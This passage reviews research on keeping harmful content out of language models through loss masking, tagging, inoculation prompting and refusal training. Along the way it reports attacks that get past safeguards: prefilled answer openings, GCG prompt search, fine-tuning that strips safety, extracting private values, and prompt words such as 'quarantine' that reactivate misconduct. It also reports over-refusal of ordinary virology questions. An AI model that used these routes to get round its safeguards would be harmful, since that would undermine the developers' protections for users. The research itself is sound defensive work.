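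The verdicts also helped the model recognize unsafe responses. The model with verdicts at both stages caught 91% of them, compared with 80% for the model with verdicts only in fine-tuning, although it raised slightly more false alarms. Average scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed (46.8 compared with 47.6 for the ordinary model). Frequent verdicts worked best against prefilling attacks, though the trend was not smooth. In models with 360 million parameters, 21% of these attacks succeeded with a verdict every 100 words, 27% with one every 200 words, 39% with one every 300 and 33% with one every 1,000.

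Li and colleagues do not describe masking the loss on the unsafe segments in pretraining, so their models were presumably trained to write those segments as well as to judge them. The two methods would be easy to combine, though no one appears to have tried it. A developer could mask the segment and keep the loss on the verdict, so that the model learns to recognise harmful text and stop without being trained to write it.

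The verdicts offer little protection once someone else controls the model. When the provider added a few of its own examples to a customer's fine-tuning data and made every answer start with a verdict, the model complied with 0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on maths problems and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without those two safeguards, it complied with 20.75% and 79.5%, respectively.

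## What happens when the labels are wrong?

Loss masking depends on a classifier to find the harmful tokens, and every classifier makes two kinds of mistake. If it misses a harmful token, the model trains on that token with the ordinary loss. If it flags a harmless token, the model still reads that token but isn't trained to predict it. Recall is the share of harmful tokens that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged tokens that are harmful. Lowering the score at which a token counts as harmful usually raises recall and reduces precision.

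### The cost of flagging harmless text

Wrongly masking a few tokens usually does little damage, because the model is still trained to predict the same words elsewhere. Suppose only two words can follow "If the program freezes, you can", and people write "kill" 90% of the time and "end" 10% of the time. A classifier built to detect violence might wrongly flag some of these sentences. The table shows which probability of "kill" would minimise the loss if the model could set its probabilities here independently of other contexts.

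| What the classifier flags | Flagged words masked | Flagged words penalised with an unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A random tenth of the next words | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Half the cases of "kill", none of "end" | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Random labelling mistakes don't bias a masked model, because they remove "kill" and "end" in proportion and leave their relative frequencies unchanged. Under the unlikelihood loss, each wrong flag trains the model against a correct word. If the classifier wrongly flags mostly "kill", masking distorts the probabilities but leaves "kill" the most likely word, while the unlikelihood loss makes "end" the most likely. Wang and colleagues therefore set a much stricter threshold for penalising text than for masking it.

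These labeling mistakes do more damage with removal than with masking, because replacing "kill" with a placeholder also hides the word from the model when it predicts the rest of the sentence.

### How many harmful tokens get through

Suppose 0.5% of a billion-token corpus is harmful, so it contains 5 million harmful tokens and 995 million harmless ones. The table shows the results for three hypothetical classifier settings, from strict to loose.

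| Recall | Share of harmless tokens flagged | Harmful tokens that keep their loss | Harmless tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 98% | 0.6% | 100,000 | 6 million |
| 99.9% | 10% | 5,000 | 99.5 million |

In the middle row, fewer than half of the masked tokens are harmful. Real filters can be this imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* had 44% precision at 98% recall, and that using it discarded over 8% of the training data.

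A recall of 98% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the number of missed harmful tokens grows with the corpus. A classifier that leaves 100,000 harmful tokens in the loss per billion would leave 2 million in the 20 billion tokens used to train a billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to undo document filtering in a model of that size. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because an attacker uses dense text on one subject after pretraining, while missed tokens are scattered through the whole run.

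### Flipping labels at random

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of bad labels directly in their medical experiments. They took the labels from their best classifier, flipped each one with a fixed probability, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. If its accuracy is $a = 0.89$ and the chance of a flip is $r$, the error rate becomes

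$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a),$$

which is about 19% when $r$ is 0.1. The first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, as measured by the compute slowdown on medical text. Further increases mattered less and less.

The formula from Marosi and Antal's chess experiments produces a curve of the same shape. Late in training, their fully masked model had about 1.4% of a normal model's odds of answering a check correctly. If 10% of the relevant tokens kept their loss, the formula gives 11%, an eightfold rise. At 20%, it gives 21%, which is less than double. By the time the curve levels off, the filter has already lost most of its effect, so the levelling off doesn't mean that models tolerate noisy labels. At an error rate of 50%, the filter would be masking tokens at random.

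Rathi and Radford measured error against labels that a program had generated, and those labels contain mistakes, so the true error rate at the start could be higher or lower than 11%. The test also flipped labels at random, which spread the misses evenly and left no part of medicine fully masked, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of passage repeatedly, such as text about a rare disease whose name it doesn't recognise. It might mask most of a subject well and leave one part completely unmasked.

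### Masking more to miss less

If misses do so much harm, a developer can lower the threshold and accept more wrongly masked text. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking at a range of thresholds. Lower thresholds brought the models closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text, provided the models were large enough. Their explanation is that a loose filter masks nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the other text in the loss, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what is left.

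The tradeoff was a higher loss on non-medical text at every size. A developer can offset some of this with more data, as Hans and colleagues did when they masked a quarter of all tokens at random and supplied a third more text. But a loose threshold first masks the subjects nearest the forbidden one. For a weapons filter, those would be ordinary biology and chemistry, and the filter would mask most of the replacement text on those subjects too.

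Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can filter well, given enough compute. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they varied the threshold of their best classifier instead of testing a bad one. A bad classifier might score some harmful passages so low that no practical threshold would catch them.

### Filtering tokens or whole documents

The threshold matters even more for a filter that works on whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared token-level and document-level filtering with 3% to 50% of tokens filtered, and the distribution of medical text explains much of the advantage of token-level filtering. In their corpus, 37% of documents were more than a tenth medical, and about 40% contained only a little medical text. If one of the latter has 1,000 tokens and 50 are medical, a document filter has to discard 950 harmless tokens or let 50 medical ones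 through.

The document classifier was the more accurate of the two at its own task, scoring 0.94 on held-out web pages against the token classifier's 0.89. The score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. But the document classifier can correctly label a page as medical and still filter out the half of it that isn't. A developer who compares filters by their classifiers' test scores could therefore choose the worse filter. Scores are more informative between classifiers of the same kind. Rathi and Radford set several token classifiers to flag exactly 20% of the corpus, and those with higher scores made better filters.

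*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a privacy experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 11,250 coding chats, most of which contained an invented private value. Their method flagged tokens in nearly all the chats, so deleting every chat with a flagged token left only 293. The model trained on those solved 28% of the test problems, compared with 67% when the researchers kept the chats and masked the flagged tokens. The deletion result comes from a single run that repeated the 293 chats about 77 times, and the repetition may explain part of the lower score.

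### Which tokens does the mask miss?

Surprise Masking finds private tokens without a description of what they look like. A public reference model that has never seen the private data computes the next-token loss on the training text. The method then masks runs of tokens whose average loss exceeds a threshold, because a password or account number should be hard for the reference model to predict, while ordinary code mostly isn't. For the private values, the researchers used runs of four tokens and masked a token only if all four runs covering it were above the threshold. They also masked exact repeats of a masked run elsewhere in the same invented person's data.

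Tyagi and colleagues describe a mask by its target token coverage, which is the share of private tokens it masks (the same as recall), and its collateral masking rate, which is the share of other tokens it masks. Developers don't have perfect labels for their training data, so the researchers estimated both rates from a small labelled sample, and the estimates closely tracked the true figures.

The dataset held 100 private values (usernames, file paths, account numbers and recovery credentials), each repeated in 100 chats. To extract a value, an attacker gave the model roughly the first three-quarters of it and sampled 128 continuations. The attack succeeded if any continuation came close to the missing part.

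| Training | Private tokens masked | Values extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0% | 66.3% |
| Strictest threshold | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Looser | 79.1% | 21.3% |
| Looser still | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| Loosest | 98.5% | 2.3% |
| Perfect labels | 100% | 0% |

Extraction fell steadily as coverage rose, and at the loosest threshold the attacker recovered no value exactly. Masking the same number of tokens at random did not help, with extraction rates between 66% and 80%. At the loosest threshold, however, the attack still worked on 9.3% of the account numbers but on none of the other values.

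Coverage alone also doesn't determine the risk. Tyagi and colleagues point out that two methods can mask the same share of private tokens and differ in extraction risk if one leaves every occurrence of a value exposed. Suppose two methods each mask 70% of the appearances in this dataset. The first masks every appearance of 70 values and misses the other 30 values, so an attacker can probably extract up to 30. The second masks 70 of the 100 appearances of each value. Whether it does better depends on how often the model must train on a value to memorise it. In the canary study by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the same model had memorised its codes by 16 appearances, so the 30 that remain here might be enough to leak all 100 values. Masking every repeat of a flagged run would protect all the values under the second method, which has found each one at least once, but it wouldn't protect the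 30 that the first method never found.

Wrongly masked tokens hurt performance more here than random ones would. In another dataset, the researchers gave each invented user a harmless coding habit, such as adding unnecessary semicolons, and tried to keep the model from learning these habits. At the threshold that worked best, the model showed a habit in 1.3% of tasks, compared with 23.6% after ordinary training, and it solved as many problems as before. A looser threshold cut the share of problems solved from 35% to 21%, whereas masking the same number of random tokens left it at 34%. The tokens to which a reference model assigns low probability include those a new model can learn most from, such as the function names of an unfamiliar library. The test had only 60 tasks, and at a still looser threshold random masking did worse, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

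A reference model's surprise is unlikely to identify most harmful text. Insults, for example, use common words in common patterns, so a reference model trained on web text will often predict them. Tyagi and colleagues tested how well surprise ranked unwanted content above acceptable content. It scored 0.89 for bad medical advice, 0.66 for insecure code and 0.5, the same as guessing, for made-up citations. Results on a labelled sample can also mislead. For documents containing information that a policy prohibited, the score was 0.74 on the researchers' own sample but 0.53 on the real test.

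### Do larger models need better labels?

The evidence is mixed on whether missed harmful text matters more at larger scale. Shilov and colleagues cite work on data poisoning in which the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed harmful text behaves the same way, a classifier with fixed recall becomes less adequate as the corpus grows. The medical experiments seem to show the opposite, since the compute slowdown grew with model size, but that slowdown is relative to an unfiltered model, and the filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew. The constant number from the poisoning work probably overstates the risk, because poisoned examples are designed to teach one consistent behaviour and stray medical sentences are not. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from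 the few samples the filter misses, and they call for tests on models beyond 7 billion parameters.

Selective gradient masking trains a reserved part of the network on harmful text and later deletes that part. It is meant to reduce how much the model retains from harmful text that the labels miss. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forbidden subject. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak into the rest of the network was equivalent to less than 1% of the missed text. With filtering, the model would have learned from all of it. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

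This happened because the gradients from unlabeled Spanish text mainly updated the reserved part of the trained model, which the model was already using for Spanish.

The advantage was smaller for biology, which is harder to separate from other text than Spanish is from English. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's own topic labels to try to keep biology out of it. At any given loss on general articles, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either of two document filters, one of which also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. The masking slowed general learning by about 5%. Fine-tuning restored biology after 92 million tokens, the same as for the stricter filter and only slightly more than the 85 million for the weaker one. The method's tolerance of bad labels therefore gave it an advantage over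 filtering before fine-tuning, but hardly any in how much fine-tuning it took to restore biology.

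## Does tagging harmful text work better than masking its loss?

No published experiment appears to have trained a masked model and a tagged model on the same harmful text, so they can only be compared across separate studies. The tagging studies use larger models than the masking studies, and those models mostly behave well by default, with less damage to related subjects than plain refusal training causes. But tagging teaches the model the harmful text and is meant to confine it to places where the tag appears, while masking is meant to avoid teaching it at all. Anyone who can supply the tag can get the text back, and in one study a single ordinary word in the prompt brought back much of the bad behaviour.

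### What a tag does to the ideal model

Suppose 100 sentences in a corpus begin "Sam called him a useless". Of these, 20 continue with "idiot", 50 with "man" and 30 with "player", and a classifier finds all the insults. The developer can mask the loss on "idiot", or can put a "bad" tag before those 20 sentences and a "good" tag before the rest. The table gives the next-word probabilities that would minimise each loss if the model could set them for this context independently of all other contexts.

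| Training | Tag in the prompt | "idiot" | "man" | "player" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | none | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Insults masked | none | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Tagged | good | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Tagged | bad | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the good tag in its prompt, the ideal tagged model behaves exactly like the ideal masked one, even when the classifier misses some insults. If it misses 2 of the 20, both models give "idiot" a probability of 2/82, or 2.4%. But the tagged model was also trained to write the insult, and will do so when its prompt contains the bad tag.

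Real models use the same weights whichever tag is present, so practice at predicting harmful text may also affect the text they produce with the good tag. But tagging still lets a model learn to predict harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flags, which masking would remove from the loss.

### Conditional training

Korbak and colleagues tested this scheme, which they call conditional training, in the same pretraining experiments as the unlikelihood loss. They gave each sentence or line of code a good or bad token, depending on whether its score passed a threshold, and started the model's output with the good token. Tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. In 4,096 samples generated without any other prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with tags.

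Tagging did best on toxicity, and filtering out the worst documents came second. If training on tagged toxic sentences had made the model's ordinary output much more toxic, tagging should have lost to filtering, so the result is mildly reassuring for models of this size (124 million parameters). But the comparison favours tagging, because the filter judged documents by their average score, and the model still trained on toxic sentences in the documents the filter kept.

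One of the other methods in the study is a soft version of loss masking. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the loss on each sentence by

$$w = e^{-t/\beta},$$

where $t$ is the sentence's toxicity score and $\beta$ sets how strict the weighting is. With $\beta = 0.5$, a sentence that scores 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.17 and one that scores zero keeps its full weight. As $\beta$ shrinks, the weight on any toxic sentence approaches zero, which is loss masking. This method improved only slightly on ordinary training and noticeably reduced the models' general ability. That counts a little against masking, but only a little, since a small weight still trains the model to write toxic text.

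Tagging did not reduce general ability much. The tagged models predicted the last word of a passage slightly better than ordinary models, but filtering did better on programming problems.

The tagged models were also fairly robust when another language model searched for prompts that would provoke harmful text. After ten rounds, their scores for toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models. But the scores rose from round to round with no clear plateau, as one would expect if the models could still write the harmful text.

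### A tag that the model learns to predict

In conditional training the tags count toward the loss, so the model learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. *Safety Pretraining* uses this side effect. It trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and inserted a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, so that the token made up 5% of the sequence, but never in safe text. A model that recognised unsafe text perfectly would therefore give the warning token a probability of about 0.05 in unsafe text and almost zero elsewhere.

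During generation, a procedure called Safe Beam Search uses that probability to detect harmful text and steer the model away from it. It keeps several candidate continuations and extends each by one token. It then checks how likely the warning token is to come next in each, discards the half of the candidates where that probability is highest, and keeps the most likely of the rest.

The researchers instruction-tuned all the models on safety data, then fine-tuned them on maths problems, which tends to wear down safety training. Afterwards, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

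| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| The full method, with tags | 8.4% |

The tags appear to account for the fall from 20.0% to 8.4%, although the 8.4% seems to include the effect of Safe Beam Search. The researchers also report that a model with tags only in its instruction tuning complied about 30% of the time, and they conclude that tagging has to start in pretraining. That comparison is hard to interpret because this model had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education texts.

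Training on only the safest text made the chatbot slightly easier to misuse. A model trained with masking still reads the unsafe text, which might be enough to avoid this problem, but the researchers didn't train a model this way.

### A tag that switches hazardous knowledge on

*Mark, Don't Erase* applies tagging to biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The model should refuse hazardous questions but still answer ordinary ones about viruses.

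The researchers started with finished chat models and continued their pretraining on 5,000 documents from a public collection on hazardous biology, mixed with 10,000 general ones. They scored each biology sentence by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation, such as gene editing, or to clinical medicine. They put a special token before the 40.5% of sentences that scored highest for manipulation. They masked the loss on the token but not on the sentences.

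They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, with the token just before each answer. They repeated 500 of these questions without the token, each followed by a refusal. Users normally get the model without the token.

The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The general score combines ordinary questions on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects.

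| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Tagging | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training without the tagged answers | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Tagging scores below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a missing answer. Refusal training alone suppressed hazardous answers more thoroughly, but the model also refused or failed many harmless questions. Tagging only in fine-tuning left accuracy on hazardous questions at 36.9%, so tagging in continued pretraining also helped.

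The abstract reports hazardous accuracy near 18% and 93% retained general performance for models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which makes the method look better than the full results do. Across the five models tested, hazardous accuracy ranged from 17.4% to 30.2%, and the smallest Qwen model and the Llama model kept only about 78% of their general score. Tagging still had the best balance of low hazardous accuracy and retained general performance in each model.

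In another test, with a single run per method, the researchers removed the answer options. The tagged model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions, but also 30.1% of the ordinary virology questions. Three language models judged whether the responses to hazardous questions contained usable detail. At least one judge found some in 6.9% of the tagged model's responses, 13.8% of RMU's and 3.5% of those from plain refusal training. RMU's model seldom refuses, and even a wrong answer can contain something useful.

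They argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it is refusing to give. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers among the 2,000 tagged ones from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only hazardous questions, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54.

This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that the model trained with removal, which knew the least medicine, learned to refuse medical questions best. But their models only had to tell medical questions from general requests, while the model here had to separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology. A small masked model that struggles to tell neurology from infectious disease would probably find the virology distinction hard.

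*Mark, Don't Erase* has no baseline that is a masked model or a model trained on filtered text. Tagging's advantage over RMU doesn't settle whether tagging works better than masking, since in the medical experiments a masked model withstood fine-tuning about three times as long as RMU did.

With the token placed at the start of its answer, the 14B model answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly, as many as the original. When the token was typed into the question instead, the model still refused 88.8% of the time. The fine-tuning data had always put the token right before the answer, so the model seems to have learned the token's position as well as its identity. The Llama model also refused 99% of general-knowledge questions when the token was typed in, so users could not unlock hazardous answers this way but could easily make the model useless.

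### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to fine-tune a model on data that teach it something useful and something bad at once. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the system prompt (the standing text at the start of a conversation) that asks for the bad behaviour during training, and they leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to behave that way by default. The instruction serves as a tag in ordinary words, and developers don't mask the loss on the bad answers.

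Part of the effect may arise simply because a model ties the behaviour to whatever text was always present during training. *Mark, Don't Erase* cites evidence that unrelated fixed phrases reproduce a substantial share of the effect.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tests whether a newly invented token would make a better inoculation prompt. A new token has no existing meaning that could clash with ordinary prompts, and developers can block the model from generating it. But the model must first learn what the token stands for. The researchers taught it this during midtraining, a form of continued pretraining just before fine-tuning, using documents about misbehaving AI systems. The documents explain that the token marks a "quarantine" context and that the AI behaves well outside it.

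They trained an open 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary pretraining text, then taught it to hold conversations. Next they fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

The model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, against 0.49 for a comparison model without the special midtraining. On six tests of misconduct outside the training domain, such as deception and stated goals, the rate was 0.17 against 0.41. When the risky advice was in German or Shakespearean English, the model still picked up the style and used it elsewhere, so it had not ignored everything it read under the token.

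Ordinary inoculation prompting did as well as midtraining or better. Models trained with it gave less risky advice than every midtrained model, showed about the same rate of misconduct outside the domain, and picked up some writing styles more fully. Midtraining did better in one reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice. The misconduct stayed confined in every midtrained run but spread in at least one run with inoculation prompting. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting was better again.

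Much of the gain may not depend on the documents being about misconduct. In control runs, the documents described a context where the AI turns every conversation to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or where nothing changes. These models still showed about 13 points less misconduct outside the domain than the untreated one, compared with about 20 points less for models trained on documents about unsafe behaviour. The subject of the documents mattered more for risky advice itself, which was about 9 points lower with the control documents and about 31 points lower with the documents about unsafe behaviour.

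The method's effect also varied with model size. It worked inconsistently in a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family, and in a 550-billion-parameter one it reduced misconduct outside the domain but not the risky advice. The researchers had tuned their settings on the 120-billion model, so the other two may have needed different ones. Adding more documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, the rate of misconduct outside the domain was lowest, at 0.19, with 300 million tokens and rose to 0.26 with 1.8 billion.

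The researchers suggest that models may learn the examples of misconduct more readily than the condition attached to them. If so, this is a weakness of keeping the loss on harmful text, because each extra document further trains the model in the misconduct.

### Prompts that resemble the tag

The researchers then tested whether the risky behaviour would return without the quarantine token. Instead of using the token, they told the model in ordinary words that it was in a certain mode.

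| System prompt | Risky advice | Misconduct outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| "simulation" mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| "sandbox" mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "quarantine" mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The word "quarantine" removed nearly all the benefit, since the comparison model had scored 0.49 and 0.41. Before the midtrained model was fine-tuned on risky advice, it showed this behavior at rates of 0.02 or less on all four prompts.

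Developers can keep a special token out of prompts, but not words like "sandbox". Many legitimate users run AI systems in sandboxes (isolated environments for testing software) and may well say so in the system prompt. The result comes from one family of models and one kind of bad data, so it doesn't show that every tag leaks this way. *Mark, Don't Erase* doesn't report a comparable test with ordinary words that resemble its token.

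### Masking the tag and not the text

Both inoculation studies mask the special token and keep the loss on the harmful text. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tests this choice by training a second model the same way but without masking the token. The two models were equally well behaved before fine-tuning on risky advice. Afterward, the model trained with the token masked was markedly safer under the plain prompt and slightly more capable in general, while both transferred writing styles about equally well.

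The researchers say they don't understand why. The difference must come from midtraining, because the conversation data didn't contain the token and the final fine-tuning had a loss only on the assistant's answers. Perhaps a model trained to predict the token learns which surroundings make it likely, and reacts to those surroundings even when the token is absent. *Safety Pretraining* relies on that kind of prediction to detect unsafe text, but a token meant as a switch should have no effect until someone supplies it. Running the "sandbox" and "quarantine" prompts on the unmasked model would test this directly, by showing whether they raise its misconduct more than the masked model's.

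The ablation is evidence for masking the loss on a label, but it didn't test masking the harmful text, which both models were trained to predict. A developer could combine the two methods by putting a tag before each harmful span and masking the loss on both the tag and the span. The model would learn that the tagged passage is unreliable without being trained to produce it. This might help, since flagging plausible wrong words in the input undid about 40% of the damage they caused, while masking their loss undid none. Nobody seems to have tried the combination on harmful text.

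### Open weights and closed models

*Mark, Don't Erase* assumes a provider that keeps the weights and lets users see only the model's output. In that setting, tagging has two advantages over masking. The provider can serve everyone with one model and supply the token only for vetted biologists. The provider can also train the model to refuse a hazardous question even when the user pastes in the relevant textbook chapter, whereas a model that merely lacks the knowledge might read the chapter and answer.

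Tagging gives less protection once anyone can download the weights. An attacker can put the token at the start of the answer, and the 14B model then performs as well on hazardous biology as an untreated model. Deleting the token from the released vocabulary would not help much, because the knowledge remains in the weights and an attacker could fine-tune away the refusals. The researchers accept that an open release would need other defences as well. Safe Beam Search has the same limitation, since it works only if the person running the model chooses to use it.

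Masking is therefore better than tagging for withholding a capability from people who have the weights, and the medical evidence suggests that removing the text is better still. To restore the capability, an attacker has to find text on the subject and train the model on it, though Rathi and Radford's models needed little text or training. If the developer only wants to change a disposition, such as rudeness, tagging may be good enough even for an open model, because it matters little if a user deliberately asks for rudeness. The developer should then test the model with prompts that resemble the tag, since ordinary users are more likely to write those by accident than the tag itself.

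## What does masking do in fine-tuning on conversations and agent transcripts?

Instruction tuning normally masks the user's prompt, so abusive user messages are left out of the loss without a classifier having to find them. Harmful text in the assistant's own turn is harder to handle because training includes it in the loss by default. The strongest result comes from keeping the opening of a harmful answer as context and applying the loss only to a refusal that follows. This made a chat model far more resistant to attacks in which the user writes the start of its answer. Masking mistakes in reasoning or agent transcripts has brought small gains or none.

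### Where the loss falls in a conversation

A training conversation contains a system prompt, one or more user messages and the assistant's replies, with special markers between them. The training code looks for the marker that opens an assistant turn, keeps the loss on that turn and sets it to zero elsewhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for this. A loss on users' questions wastes training signal because the model's job is to answer them, and it may also lead the model to memorise prompts. A masked prompt still affects what the model stores about the answer, as the canary study showed.

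Some developers mask more than this. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of chatbots that play characters, computes the loss on the final turn alone, so the earlier dialogue and the characters' biographies serve only as context. This also masks any rude reply earlier in the conversation, but the model still learns from the final turn how to continue after it.

### When the prompt gets a loss too

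OpenAI's fine-tuning service once gave prompt tokens a default loss weight of 0.01, saying this could stabilise training when answers were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten weights between 0 and 1. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets and scored each of the 60 fine-tuned models on 13 benchmarks.

On the two datasets where answers were longer than prompts, the weight was not significantly related to the scores. On the third, where the average answer was about a twelfth as long as the prompt, a moderate weight did best, and the fitted curve peaked at about 0.24. The gain was under 2 percentage points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, but it reached about 20 points on the two benchmarks that ask for long answers, where a weight near 1 was best.

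The way Huerta-Enochian and Ko built the third dataset may explain that large gain. They took examples with long answers and reversed them, so that the long answer became part of the prompt and the model had to work out the original prompt from it. A loss on the prompt therefore gives the model practice at writing long answers, which those two benchmarks test. Huerta-Enochian and Ko attribute the benefit to regularisation, in which the extra loss keeps the model from fitting a small target too closely. They found little support for OpenAI's explanation about stability.

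In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested instruction modelling, which applies the full training loss to the prompt, except for template markers. Across seven datasets, it raised a Llama 2 7B model's average score on 18 standard tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The abstract reports a gain of over 100% on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, but this was with one training dataset, where the win rate rose from 4.4% to a still poor 9.8%. With a small, carefully chosen dataset, the rate stayed at 33%. The method helped most when prompts were long and answers short, and Shi and colleagues don't propose it as a replacement for the usual practice of masking the prompt.

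Their results on safety are less clear, since the average score on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and ethics rose for four of the seven datasets and fell for three. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that some weight on the prompt usually helped, and that their best models were better starting points for later preference training. None of the three studies was about harmful prompts. If a dataset's prompts include many abusive messages, a loss on the prompt would train the model to write them, so a developer who wants the regularising effect would have to mask those messages separately.

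### Training a refusal after a harmful opening

Safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of a model's reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using 330 harmful requests. The base Llama 2 7B model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training a model to open with an apology can therefore make it look safe. The chat version of Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies.

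The weakness is easy to see in the probabilities. Let $x$ be a request and $h$ a harmful answer whose first token is $h_1$. Then

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose safety training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, but the probability of the rest given that token is still 1. The model then never writes the answer on its own, but anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest.

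To change the second factor, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer, cut it off after $k$ tokens and attached a refusal $r$. They trained on

$$-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

which puts a loss on the refusal and none on the harmful opening. The opening is thus a masked span inside the assistant's own turn. As with the masked insult, the model learns directly how to continue after the span, which here means refusing. The training text reads strangely, because the refusal breaks in partway through a sentence. That is probably why ordinary training data contain nothing like it.

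They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve general ability, they also trained on harmless requests paired with the original model's answers. The table shows how often each attack produced harmful output.

| Attack | Original chat model | After the extra training |
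|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the automated prompt search, on the same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling with varied settings, same requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%, so the cost was small.

The longest opening tested was 40 tokens, well within the range used in training, so the table doesn't show what happens when an attacker writes 200 tokens. Some of the gain against the other two attacks may come from the ordinary refusals that made up half the safety examples. The table also compares the result with the original model rather than with one trained on the same text with a loss on the harmful opening, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. There is still a clear reason to mask the opening, since a loss on it would train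 the model to begin the harmful answer.

### Later work on recovering from a bad start

Several groups have since moved the bad start into the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which the researchers write the first part of the reasoning, making it unsafe for harmful requests and overly cautious for harmless ones. The model earns a high reward only by overriding this inserted reasoning. Including the overly cautious examples is sensible, because a model trained only to recover from unsafe starts might learn to refuse everything.

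*Self-ReSET* (2026) collects the model's own unsafe reasoning. A separate safety classifier checks each step, and two flagged steps in a row mark the reasoning as unsafe. The model then practises on the mistakes it currently makes, which may differ from those in examples from another model. *AdvChain* (2025) fine-tunes on flawed reasoning that is then corrected. An ordinary loss on all of this text would teach the model to write the flaw as well as the correction, so whether to mask the flaw matters more here than in reinforcement learning.

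*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a related method in which the model learns to write a reset token that discards everything it has written and restarts the answer.

The loss should also cover the whole refusal. Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on harmful data and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For 68 of these, the model put a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 on opening with a refusal, but it went on to write harmful content for 52 of the 68. Qi and colleagues' loss covers every word of the refusal, but a developer who trained on only the first few words would probably reproduce the shallow safety that the method is meant to fix.

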